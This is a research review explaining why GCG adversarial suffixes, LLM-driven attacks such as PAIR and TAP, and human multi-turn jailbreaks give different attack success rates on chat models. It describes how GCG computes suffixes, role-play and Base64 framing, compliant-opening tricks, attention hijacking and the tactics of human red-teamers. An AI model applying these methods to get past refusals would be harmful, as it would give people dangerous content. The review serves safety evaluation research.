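# Why automated suffix attacks and hand-written jailbreaks can disagree about a chat model's safety

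## Refusals, jailbreaks and the attack success rate

Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Researchers test refusals by attacking a model themselves and reporting the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds. This rate can depend heavily on the kind of attack. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with an added defence that works on the model's internal activations. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that computes a string of text to add to the end of a request, succeeded on 7 of 240 harmful requests (2.9%). Experienced testers typing into a chat window succeeded on 124 of them (51.7%).

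Both figures are for the same model and the same requests, so the difference must come from the attacks or from how they were scored.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model begins as a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of internet text. This gives it abilities its developer may not want to offer everyone. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the usual next steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a small, carefully written set of ideal replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chat model learns to produce replies that the separate model scores highly. The chat model can learn to refuse harmful requests at either step, because the ideal replies to those requests are refusals and the raters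 prefer replies that refuse.

Refusal training can use a small dataset. An experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used 80 harmful requests, each paired with one of eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. Training made three passes over this set. The set included harmless instructions because a model trained only on refusals might learn to refuse everything. Commercial developers apply the same principle with far more data.

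Safety training makes a large difference when harmful requests are plainly worded. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of models on undisguised harmful requests. Zephyr 7B, whose makers had tuned it for helpfulness but not trained it to avoid harmful output, attempted 83% of the requests in a standard set. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had put through several rounds of attack and retraining, attempted none.

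However, the model infers from examples which requests to refuse, and wording alone can change whether it refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that opened with a blunt request to be told how to do it.

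OpenAI responded by shifting the emphasis of training from the user's apparent intent to the content of the reply, an approach it built into GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A clearly unsafe reply therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still get a substantial one. A model trained this way often gives partial answers, so when measuring jailbreaks, checking for a refusal is no longer a good way to tell whether the model behaved safely.

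Newer models resist plain harmful requests better than the models on which researchers first developed most of these attacks. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 116 jailbreak attacks, reports this improvement but notes that it does not extend to jailbreaks, which still get through.

### Three families of attack

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, unlike in the usual form of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document that another person's model will read. A jailbreak also differs from fine-tuning the refusals away, which requires changing the model itself. A jailbreak changes only the input, and there are three main ways to produce that input.

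One way to find a jailbreak is to compute it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that often makes no sense to a reader. The algorithm looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. At each step it uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output, to pick out promising token swaps, then tries a batch of them and keeps the best. In the original experiments the suffix was 20 tokens long and the search ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 trials. The search is slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics chip to run the attack for a single request on a 7-billion-parameter model. In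 October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) still called gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, because the space of possible prompts is vast and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects.

Another way is to have a language model write the jailbreak. The best-known early example of such an LLM-driven attack is PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes a new version. The prompts are readable, and the attack often needs no more than twenty queries, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the PAIR work. A related attack called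 TAP explores several lines of revision at once, branching like a tree.

The oldest way to make a jailbreak is for a person to write it. Hand-written jailbreaks vary widely. Some are stock prompts that circulate online, typically a role-play script with a blank for the harmful request. Others come from red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, working on one particular model and adapting as it responds. Their jailbreaks can also be very different from ordinary conversation. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most of them written by experienced red-teamers in Anthropic's bug bounty programme and at the British and American government AI institutes. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers to disguise both the question and the answer.

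The word "automated" causes much confusion because it covers both computed suffixes and LLM-driven attacks, which can give opposite results on the same model. The figures below, from Mazeika and colleagues, show the percentage of text requests on which each method succeeded. All three models are small and date from 2023 or early 2024, so the pattern in the figures matters more than their values, which are only of historical interest as measures of safety.

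| Model | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Stock human prompts | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5 | 53.5 | 51.0 | 39.0 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| R2D2 | 5.5 | 48.0 | 60.8 | 13.6 | 14.2 |

Mazeika and colleagues trained the model R2D2 specifically to withstand GCG. It did, but TAP still succeeded against it on three in five requests. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, by contrast, GCG succeeded more than three times as often as either LLM-driven attack. A report that a model "resists automated attacks" is therefore not very informative unless it names the attacks.

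The column for stock human prompts covers tests in which software inserted each request into a fixed set of scripts that people had already shared. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the scripts did no better than asking directly. That result can't be compared with the 51.7% that live testers reached on the defended Llama 3, because the two kinds of "human" attack have little in common except that people wrote them.

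### What the attacker knows and can do

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and knows, and what access and resources the attacker has. Every evaluation has one, even if nobody has written it down. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model into three parts: the criteria for a successful attack, the range of harmful goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, including its resources and constraints.

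The attack families differ most sharply in the access they require. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which GCG requires. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access into two kinds, because some services return the probabilities the model gave to each token as well as the text, while others return only text. A consumer chat window gives even less access. Some programming interfaces let a customer rewrite the model's earlier replies or supply the opening words of the next one, but the people in the Llama 3 test could do neither.

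Those testers succeeded far more often than GCG, even though they had much less access than GCG, which worked directly from the weights. Unlike GCG, they could build up an attack over several turns of conversation, perhaps through questions that each looked harmless, instead of having to succeed with one message. About 92% of their successes on harmful requests, across the four defences in the study, took more than one turn. PAIR revises its prompts repeatedly but still counts as a single-turn attack, because the target model sees each new prompt without the earlier ones.

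An attacker without access to a model's weights can still compute a suffix on an open model and try it on the closed one, which researchers call transfer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The success rate depended heavily on the target. At least one of a handful of suffixes worked on 86.6% of the requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 1.8% for the requests alone. The rate with suffixes was 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

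Attack success rates also depend on how much effort the attacker makes. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test, whereas many evaluations run a standard attack with its standard settings. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, on the grounds that a defence offers little protection if a day's work on rented chips can break it. Li and colleagues gave each tester at most 30 minutes per request. Both choices are reasonable, but they measure resistance to different amounts of effort.

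### From attacks to a percentage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. Measuring it requires a set of requests, an attack, a judge and a rule for counting attempts.

HarmBench, a benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, is a common source of requests. It contains 510 "behaviours", or specific harmful things to get a model to do, across seven areas that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Of these, 200 are short and self-contained, 100 come with background text, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 110 involve an image. The designers tried to remove requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. They also set aside 410 behaviours as a test set and barred researchers from tuning attacks or defences on it. Nasr and colleagues used the benchmark in 2025, and *Before Retrieval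 Begins* draws on it in October 2026.

A HarmBench evaluation runs in three steps. The attack turns each behaviour into one or more test cases, which are the prompts it will actually send. The target model replies to each, writing up to 512 tokens and always choosing its most likely next token, so that a repeat run gives the same reply. A judge then marks each reply as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. For a single behaviour y, the result is

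ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the test cases, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to one of them, and c is the judge. Averaging over all the behaviours gives the headline figure.

For most behaviours the judge is a language model, a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for this purpose and that agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. It counts a reply as a success for the attacker if the reply is a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour, even a poor one, so a malicious program that would not run still counts. The aim was to measure whether the model's safeguards held, separately from its ability to do the task. A high ASR therefore shows that the model often complied, but it doesn't measure how useful the replies were.

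The rule for counting attempts can matter as much as the judge, though it gets less attention. The formula above averages over test cases. Other evaluations give the attacker several tries and count the request as broken if any of them works. One version of this is the ensemble ASR, the share of requests that at least one attack in a set can break. On the defended Llama 3, GCG and five other automated attacks had an ensemble ASR of 8.3%, nearly three times the figure for GCG alone but far below the 51.7% for human testers. However, up to three testers could attempt the same request, sending as many messages as time allowed. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison of the two rates.

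Such a disagreement has three main interpretations. The first is that automated attacks miss weaknesses that people readily find, so a low automated attack success rate makes a model look safer than it is. The second is that people miss weaknesses that only a computed search can find, so resistance to hand-written jailbreaks can be just as misleading. The third is that much of the difference comes from how evaluators count success, including how many attempts they allow and which judge they use.

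## How a computed suffix and a hand-written prompt get past a refusal

People and computed searches can find different weaknesses only if their attacks work differently, and to some extent they do. GCG treats the model as a mathematical function and searches for an input that produces a chosen output, whereas a person relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, play a part or read an unusual format. But both often try to control the first few words of the reply, and both can weaken the signal inside the model that normally leads to a refusal.

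### How GCG builds a suffix

A computer search needs a goal it can score. "A harmful answer" is a poor goal because a request has many possible answers and the attacker may not know any of them. Zou and colleagues therefore had GCG search for a suffix that makes the model start its reply with a short phrase agreeing to the request and restating it, which they expected the model to follow with an answer. Without the restatement, the search might find a suffix that gets the model to agree to something else, such as forgetting the request and telling a joke.

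GCG scores a suffix by how likely it makes this opening. A language model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the opening, each one given those before it, yields the probability of the whole phrase. The loss, which the search tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log p(target opening | request + suffix)

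The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the opening, about 0.7 if the probability is 50%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%.

Lowering the loss is difficult because the attacker has to replace whole tokens and can't adjust them slightly, as an attacker can with the pixels of an image when targeting an image classifier. Vicuna and Llama 2, the main targets in the original experiments, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A 20-token suffix therefore has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, and there are about 640,000 ways to change just one of its tokens.

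GCG starts from a placeholder, such as a row of exclamation marks, and improves it in rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix. The gradient has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry estimates how the loss would change if that token took the position.
2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens at each position. With 20 positions, this gives a shortlist of 5,120 swaps.
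3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlist and run the model on each one to measure its real loss.
4. Adopt the swap with the lowest loss and begin the next round.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The gradient's estimates are accurate enough to shortlist swaps but not to make the final choice. The search is called "greedy" because it always takes the best available swap, even if a worse one might lead to a better suffix later.

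A full search of 500 rounds makes 256,000 evaluations for one short string but covers very little of the search space. Each round measures fewer than one in a thousand of the possible single-token changes.

Small changes to the search method can greatly affect how often it succeeds. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, works almost identically to GCG, but it picks a single position at the start of each round and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and measured how often each made Llama 2 7B Chat produce an exact harmful sentence. GCG succeeded on 57% of the sentences and AutoPrompt on 3%. Two other gradient-based methods never succeeded. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no working suffix exists.

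The search also never checks whether the model goes on to give a harmful answer. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that some suffixes produced an agreeable opening, but the model then refused anyway.

### Suffixes that work on many requests and many models

An attacker can avoid repeating the search for every request by finding a universal suffix, which works on many requests. To find one, GCG adds up the losses for a set of requests and looks for swaps that lower the total. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, introducing each new one only when the current suffix worked on all the earlier ones. Every candidate has to be tried on every request in use, so the search can take up to 25 × 256,000, or 6.4 million, evaluations per model.

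Once the attacker has such a suffix, using it on a new request takes almost no extra work. A single suffix computed for Llama 2 7B Chat worked on 84 of 100 requests not used in the search. Separate searches for individual requests succeeded on only 56 of another 100, which suggests that some of them missed suffixes that would have worked.

Even a suffix computed for one request often works on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues computed 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

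Adding up losses also helps a suffix transfer to a closed model. Zou and colleagues searched on up to four open models at once, hoping that a suffix that worked on all of them would work elsewhere. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models kept falling. The suffix had started to depend on peculiarities of the models used in the search.

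Closed models also responded differently from one another. Joining three suffixes into one long string raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29.1% to 24.2%. GPT-4 more often replied to the longer string by asking what the user meant. A suffix can therefore fail to transfer because it confused the target model or because the attacker searched for too long, and neither reason has much to do with how firmly the model refuses.

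### Why ordinary language works

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the best-known explanation of hand-written jailbreaks, tracing them to two weaknesses in safety training. They tested 30 prompting methods on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests taken mainly from the companies' own red-teaming, and labelled the replies by hand.

Wei and colleagues called one weakness competing objectives. Chat models are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a person can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the other two. One method adds rules that forbid apologies, disclaimers and words common in refusals. It worked on 8 of the 32 requests to GPT-4. When Wei and colleagues reversed the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers, it worked on none.

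Another method tells the model to start its reply with a particular compliant phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and a refusal is then unlikely to come after the phrase. This worked on 7 of the 32 requests, but on only 2 when the phrase was a neutral greeting. The numbers are small, but the two controls are useful because they change the content of the instructions but barely change the format.

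Like a hand-written prompt that asks for a compliant opening, GCG tries to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request. Zou and colleagues took this idea from earlier work on hand-written jailbreaks, and they compared asking for the opening with computing a suffix to produce it. Asking raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 8.0% to 13.1%, while the best single suffix transferred from open models reached 34.5%.

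The other weakness, which Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization, is that safety training does not cover every kind of input the model can handle. Safety training uses far fewer and more conventional examples than the training before it, so a model may learn to read a format without learning to refuse requests written in it. Their main example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Encoding requests in Base64 and telling the model to answer in the same code worked for 11 of 32 requests to GPT-4 and 12 of 32 to Claude v1.3. It worked only once on GPT-3.5, mostly because that less capable model couldn't read the encoded requests.

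Training against one jailbreak format did not carry over to others. With a popular role-play script, GPT-4 complied with 24 of the 32 harmful requests and Claude v1.3 with none. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, but the model complied with 15 of the requests when each was placed among several unrelated ones. The strongest attacks combined several techniques in one prompt, and GPT-4 complied with 30 of the 32 requests under one of these. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) used the same approach to test the mismatch explanation, combining techniques that a model could resist individually.

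Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of either company's models, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. Both causes also apply, at least loosely, to computed suffixes, because a string of nonsense is an unusual input and GCG exploits the model's tendency to continue what it has started. But neither cause explains why one nonsense string works when another of the same length does nothing, so researchers have had to look inside the model for an explanation.

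### Escalation over several turns

Wei and colleagues studied single messages and left longer conversations as an open question. In a conversation, an attacker usually starts with something the model will answer, then moves towards the real goal by asking for only a little more each time.

Mia and colleagues describe this attack as a loop of message, reply and score. The loop resembles PAIR's, but each turn builds on the conversation so far. The attacker varies the messages while pursuing the same harmful goal. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold before the attacker runs out of turns.

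The two causes suggest why escalation might work. The model's earlier answers become part of its input, and once it has helped with half of a task, a refusal is a less natural continuation. Those answers act like the compliant opening, except that the model wrote them over several replies without being forced to. Each message can also look milder than the requests in safety training. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the single-message methods.

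It is also unclear how often attackers need to escalate. *ADVERSA* (2026) used a language model to attack three commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with five conversations for each. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, and three of those succeeded with the first message, for example by presenting the request as graduate research. In the fourth, the attacker met a firm refusal and then found a framing that worked. By contrast, the great majority of the human successes that Li and colleagues recorded took more than one turn. The defences in their study stopped most single-message attacks, so the testers may have had little choice but to use several turns. The *ADVERSA* sample is also very small, and the attacking model sometimes refused to write an attack.

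### The refusal signal inside a model

As a model processes each token, its layers update a long list of numbers called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that controls refusal. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction, a combination of activations that is stronger for harmful requests.

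This direction helps cause refusal. When Arditi and colleagues erased it from 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

They then tested how a computed adversarial suffix affected the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with a working adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The model's activation along that direction was strong for the plain instructions and stayed strong with the random suffix. It dropped to about the level of a harmless request with the adversarial suffix, so the effect depended on the particular tokens in the suffix.

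Part of the reason was the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally took information from the harmful instruction, but took it from the adversarial suffix instead when one was present. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that this analysis covered one suffix on one model.

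### How suffixes take over attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They combined suffixes and requests into nearly 900,000 prompts for Gemma 2 2B and repeated the most important measurements on small Qwen and Llama models. They focused on the fixed marker tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's message and the model's reply, which are the last tokens the model processes before it begins to answer.

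One experiment used 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking the path to the marker tokens made almost every jailbreak fail, while blocking other paths did so only occasionally. In a second test, the compliant opening was supplied so that the suffix no longer had to produce it. For most suffixes, blocking the path to the marker tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks. The suffix must therefore do something beyond forcing the first few words, even though GCG's loss rewards nothing else.

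A reverse version of the test used 300 failed attacks, each paired with a successful attack on the same request. Copying only the attention outputs at the marker tokens from the successful run into the failed one turned most of the failures into successes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly a suffix affected the marker tokens by calculating the share of the attention output at the last marker that came from each part of the prompt. They compared GCG suffixes with five other types of added text, including random words, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak that demanded a cooperative opening. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other type, and in some layers the harmful request contributed almost nothing. They call this hijacking.

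Suffixes that hijacked attention more strongly also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was clearest. This is moderate, so hijacking explains only part of why some suffixes work better than others. The correlation also held among prompts that the model refused, so it wasn't simply a side effect of successful attacks.

The best evidence that hijacking matters comes from suppressing it. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's message to the marker tokens, using GCG prompts that had succeeded about 60% of the time. Success fell to 9% on Gemma 2 and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B, while scores on general tests of ability fell by roughly two percentage points or less. They tested this only against GCG, so the result doesn't show whether the same change would stop hand-written jailbreaks.

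### What role play does inside a model

Hand-written prompts can weaken refusal at the same place. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four role-play settings, such as a military briefing and a historical case study, and placed harmful requests inside them without changing the requests' wording. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On plain requests, the refusal rate ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, depending on the model and benchmark. In the role-play settings, it averaged between 0% and 10.4%.

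Each harmful request had a harmless twin with the same topic and form, and a score measured how differently the model processed the two. A score near 1 means that the difference in activations is as strong as it would be without the role play, and a score near 0 means that it has almost disappeared. In the later layers of three models, requests that got past the refusal scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the marker tokens. When the model still refused, the score at the marker tokens was 0.26 to 0.30.

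So the activations still reflected the harm at the request, but little of that difference remained where the reply begins. Restoring the missing difference at the marker tokens brought refusals back, and in the best settings it did so every time. These tests were exploratory and used the same requests to build and test the correction. One later edit to activations at the same place also raised Gemma's refusals of harmless requests by 87.4 percentage points. The later edits clearly influenced refusal, but they didn't specifically restore the model's caution about harm.

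The effect of each part of a role play also depended on the other parts. Adding a scenario to a prompt that already had detailed task instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 points, and then adding a persona raised it by another 12.4. This fits the earlier finding that combined techniques work better than single ones, and helps explain why a person who keeps adjusting a prompt can succeed where one fixed script fails.

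Chat models of this kind process text from left to right, so a suffix can't change the activations at a request that comes before it. It can only affect how much information from the request reaches the tokens after the suffix. A role play usually begins before the request, so it can change how the model processes the request itself.

### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

Two 2024 studies that covered both computed and hand-written attacks found that the two kinds have much in common. One of them, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), measured how different types of jailbreak shifted a model's activations, then subtracted the shift for one type while the model was processing another. Subtracting the shift from GCG suffixes blocked every previously successful jailbreak tested on three models, and most of those jailbreaks were readable prompts.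 Subtracting a random shift of the same size left between 57% and 66% of them working. Subtracting shifts from readable jailbreaks could also block GCG.

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested seven attack methods on five models and similarly found that the attacks strengthened parts of the network that favour agreement and weakened parts that favour refusal.

Ball and colleagues reasonably took their result as a sign that the jailbreaks share a component, but that component may lie near the end of the process. If every successful jailbreak ends by weakening refusal, a correction that strengthens refusal will block them all, however they weaken it. Their other measurements are consistent with jailbreaks weakening refusal in different ways. Most jailbreaks made a prompt look less harmful in the model's activations, but the size of this effect did not match the success rate. One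 role-play script worked on 97% of requests to Qwen 14B, though it reduced apparent harmfulness comparatively little.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) concluded in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether each attempt would succeed. On types of attack the classifiers had already seen, accuracy was at least 70% for all five models and above 80% for three. On a type they had not seen, it was usually below 70% on average and often worse than guessing. The classifiers may instead have learned to recognise the style of each attack, which would also explain why they did poorly on new types.

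In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two signals separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether the model is about to refuse. A well-known hand-written persona prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Prompts from PAIR, the LLM-driven attack, suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal in place. An attack that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both. Readable prompts therefore do not all work in the same way, and the difference between PAIR and the persona prompt might matter for a defence. Chua and colleagues did not test GCG.

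Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified 11 directions that all made models refuse, but in different styles. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions could control refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested attacks that supply the compliant opening directly, and found that strengthening a single refusal direction never restored refusal under the strongest version. If several signals can produce a refusal, two attacks can both defeat it without disabling the same signals.

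### How far the two routes overlap

The evidence suggests that computed suffixes and hand-written prompts are similar mainly in their effect. Both can weaken refusal just before the reply begins, and both benefit from the model's tendency to continue a compliant opening. Their success rates are therefore partly related, and a model with weak refusals, such as Vicuna, is likely to comply under almost any attack.

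The attacks overlap less in what they need to get that far. GCG has to find one of the rare strings that dominate attention, which depends on how informative the gradients are, how long the search runs and whether the target phrase suits the model. A person needs a framing that the model can understand and that its safety training has not covered. A developer can make one of these harder without affecting the other. For example, safety training on role play helps against role-play prompts, and making the gradients less informative hinders GCG but not a person writing prompts by hand.

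The two kinds of attack can therefore have very different success rates on the same model. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), GCG was ineffective on both models tested, while harmful requests reworded to look harmless succeeded 70% of the time. HarmBench found the opposite on Llama 2 7B. The figures that Arditi and colleagues reproduced from it show the same pattern for the 70B version, where GCG succeeded on 36% of requests and stock human prompts on none.

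Most of this research on model internals used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, because it requires access to the weights. It is still uncertain whether the largest commercial models process these attacks the same way.

Each method can also succeed where the other fails. Zou and colleagues computed suffixes that worked on most requests to GPT-3.5, then had a team member spend at most 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed. Simple changes, such as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

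## The view that automated attacks make a model look safer than it is

A successful jailbreak shows that a model will comply with a harmful request. A failed attack shows much less, because the attacker may have missed an input that works. An attack success rate is therefore a lower limit on how vulnerable the model is. If V is the share of harmful requests for which some working jailbreak exists, and the judge makes no mistakes, then

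ASR of one attack ≤ ensemble ASR ≤ V

A tester who measures 3% knows that V is at least 3%, but it could still be 95%. People who hold this view think the rate measured with automated attacks is often far below V, and that skilled people get much closer to V than the usual algorithms do.

Earlier work on image classifiers gave researchers reason to expect automated attacks to outperform people. Nasr and colleagues recount that simple algorithms that needed little computation fooled those classifiers far more reliably than any person could, and that researchers then tried the same approach on language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that it worked less well there because an attacker has no exact formula for a harmful answer and must swap whole tokens. They conclude that the best attacks now often come from human experts. However, they base this comparison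 on the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, so their paper adds an explanation but little independent evidence.

### The Scale AI experiment

Most of the team behind that experiment worked at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers. Li and colleagues objected that developers were testing their defences almost entirely with automated attacks that send a single message, whereas real users hold conversations. They attacked each of four recent defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, with the same 240 HarmBench requests.

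RR (also known as circuit breakers) and LAT (latent adversarial training) both work on the model's internal activations. DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through a harmful reply. CYGNET, a closed model from Gray Swan AI, also uses circuit breaking. Li and colleagues left out defences trained against one particular attack, which might have done well only on that attack.

They ran six automated attacks with HarmBench's default settings. GCG and its predecessor AutoPrompt used the model's gradients, while the other four, including PAIR, needed only its outputs.

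The human testers were professionals, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. They worked in a chat window and could choose among three levels of randomness in the replies. Each had up to 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages. If the first tester got only part of the harmful answer, a second started from scratch. If a reviewer later rejected a claimed success, a third person could try. None of them saw the others' attempts.

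Lenient scoring is unlikely to explain the human results. A human jailbreak counted as a success only if the tester, a reviewer and finally OpenAI's GPT-4o model all judged it successful. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved, depending on the defence. An automated attack counted if GPT-4o and one human reviewer judged it successful. Li and colleagues also checked 100 replies that GPT-4o had marked harmless in the automated tests and found no missed successes.

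The table gives the percentage of the 240 requests on which each kind of attack succeeded.

| Defence | GCG | Any of six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 2.9 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 2.9 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| CYGNET | 0 (published) | 0 (published) | 70.4 |

People beat the six automated attacks combined by between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points on the three defences tested against both. With 240 requests, sampling variation in the human figures is about six points either way, so the gaps are much too large to be due to chance.

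The DERTA row also shows how little one automated attack may reveal. No single attack succeeded on more than 35% of the requests, but at least one of the six succeeded on 68.3%, so the attacks must have worked on largely different requests. An evaluation with GCG alone would have missed about half of what the other five could find.

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures in the CYGNET row directly. They could not run the automated attacks on this closed model, so they took the zeros from its developers' own paper, which used the same requests but perhaps a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The 70.4% is a strict count because it includes only jailbreaks that worked before CYGNET's circuit breaker triggered. Testers could continue past that point through the programming interface, which raised the figure to 77.5%.

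### Automated results gave the wrong ranking

A developer might accept that automated attacks understate the danger and still use them to compare defences. If the measured attack success rates were all too low by a similar factor, the safest model would still have the lowest rate.

The results contradict this. CYGNET looked stronger than RR under automated attack, with a published attack success rate of 0% compared with 8.3% for RR, but people broke CYGNET on 70.4% of requests and RR on 51.7%. The doubt about CYGNET's zeros applies here too, but LAT and RR show a similar problem, and Li and colleagues tested both themselves. GCG succeeded equally often against the two defences. Three of the other attacks never succeeded against LAT, while each broke RR on one to three requests. Those three attacks alone would make LAT look slightly safer than RR, but people broke LAT on 57 more requests.

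The time testers needed to break a model was also a poor guide to how often it resisted them. Successful attacks took 17.3 minutes on average against LAT and 13.9 minutes against RR, even though RR resisted human testers on far more requests.

Li and colleagues report that automated attacks also had more difficulty than people with some subjects, such as harassment and bullying. A low success rate for automated attacks could therefore mislead a developer about which kinds of harm the model handles well, besides understating its overall vulnerability.

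### How the testers got through

Li and colleagues sorted the successful jailbreaks by main tactic, using seven categories that grew out of Scale AI's commercial work. Testers could disguise the harmful content, set the request in a story or an emergency, demand a particular output format, plant specific text for the model to work from, or get the model to repeat and expand on a harmful statement. They could also split the request into a series of questions that each looked harmless, or simply ask for the harmful content directly.

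Disguised requests, series of harmless-looking requests, and direct requests all worked against all four defences. It is surprising that direct requests worked, since the models were built to refuse them. None of these tactics needed technical knowledge of the model.

The testers' written comments suggest that adapting to each defence mattered more than any particular tactic. They noticed that certain words made RR's replies collapse into gibberish and ended any useful conversation, so they gave the same ideas new names. They could often persuade DERTA to comply after it had refused. One tester had relied on a trick of reversed meanings against CYGNET, found LAT almost immune to it, and had to develop another approach. These comments are only anecdotes from an optional survey, but they describe a kind of adaptation that an attack with fixed default settings can't make.

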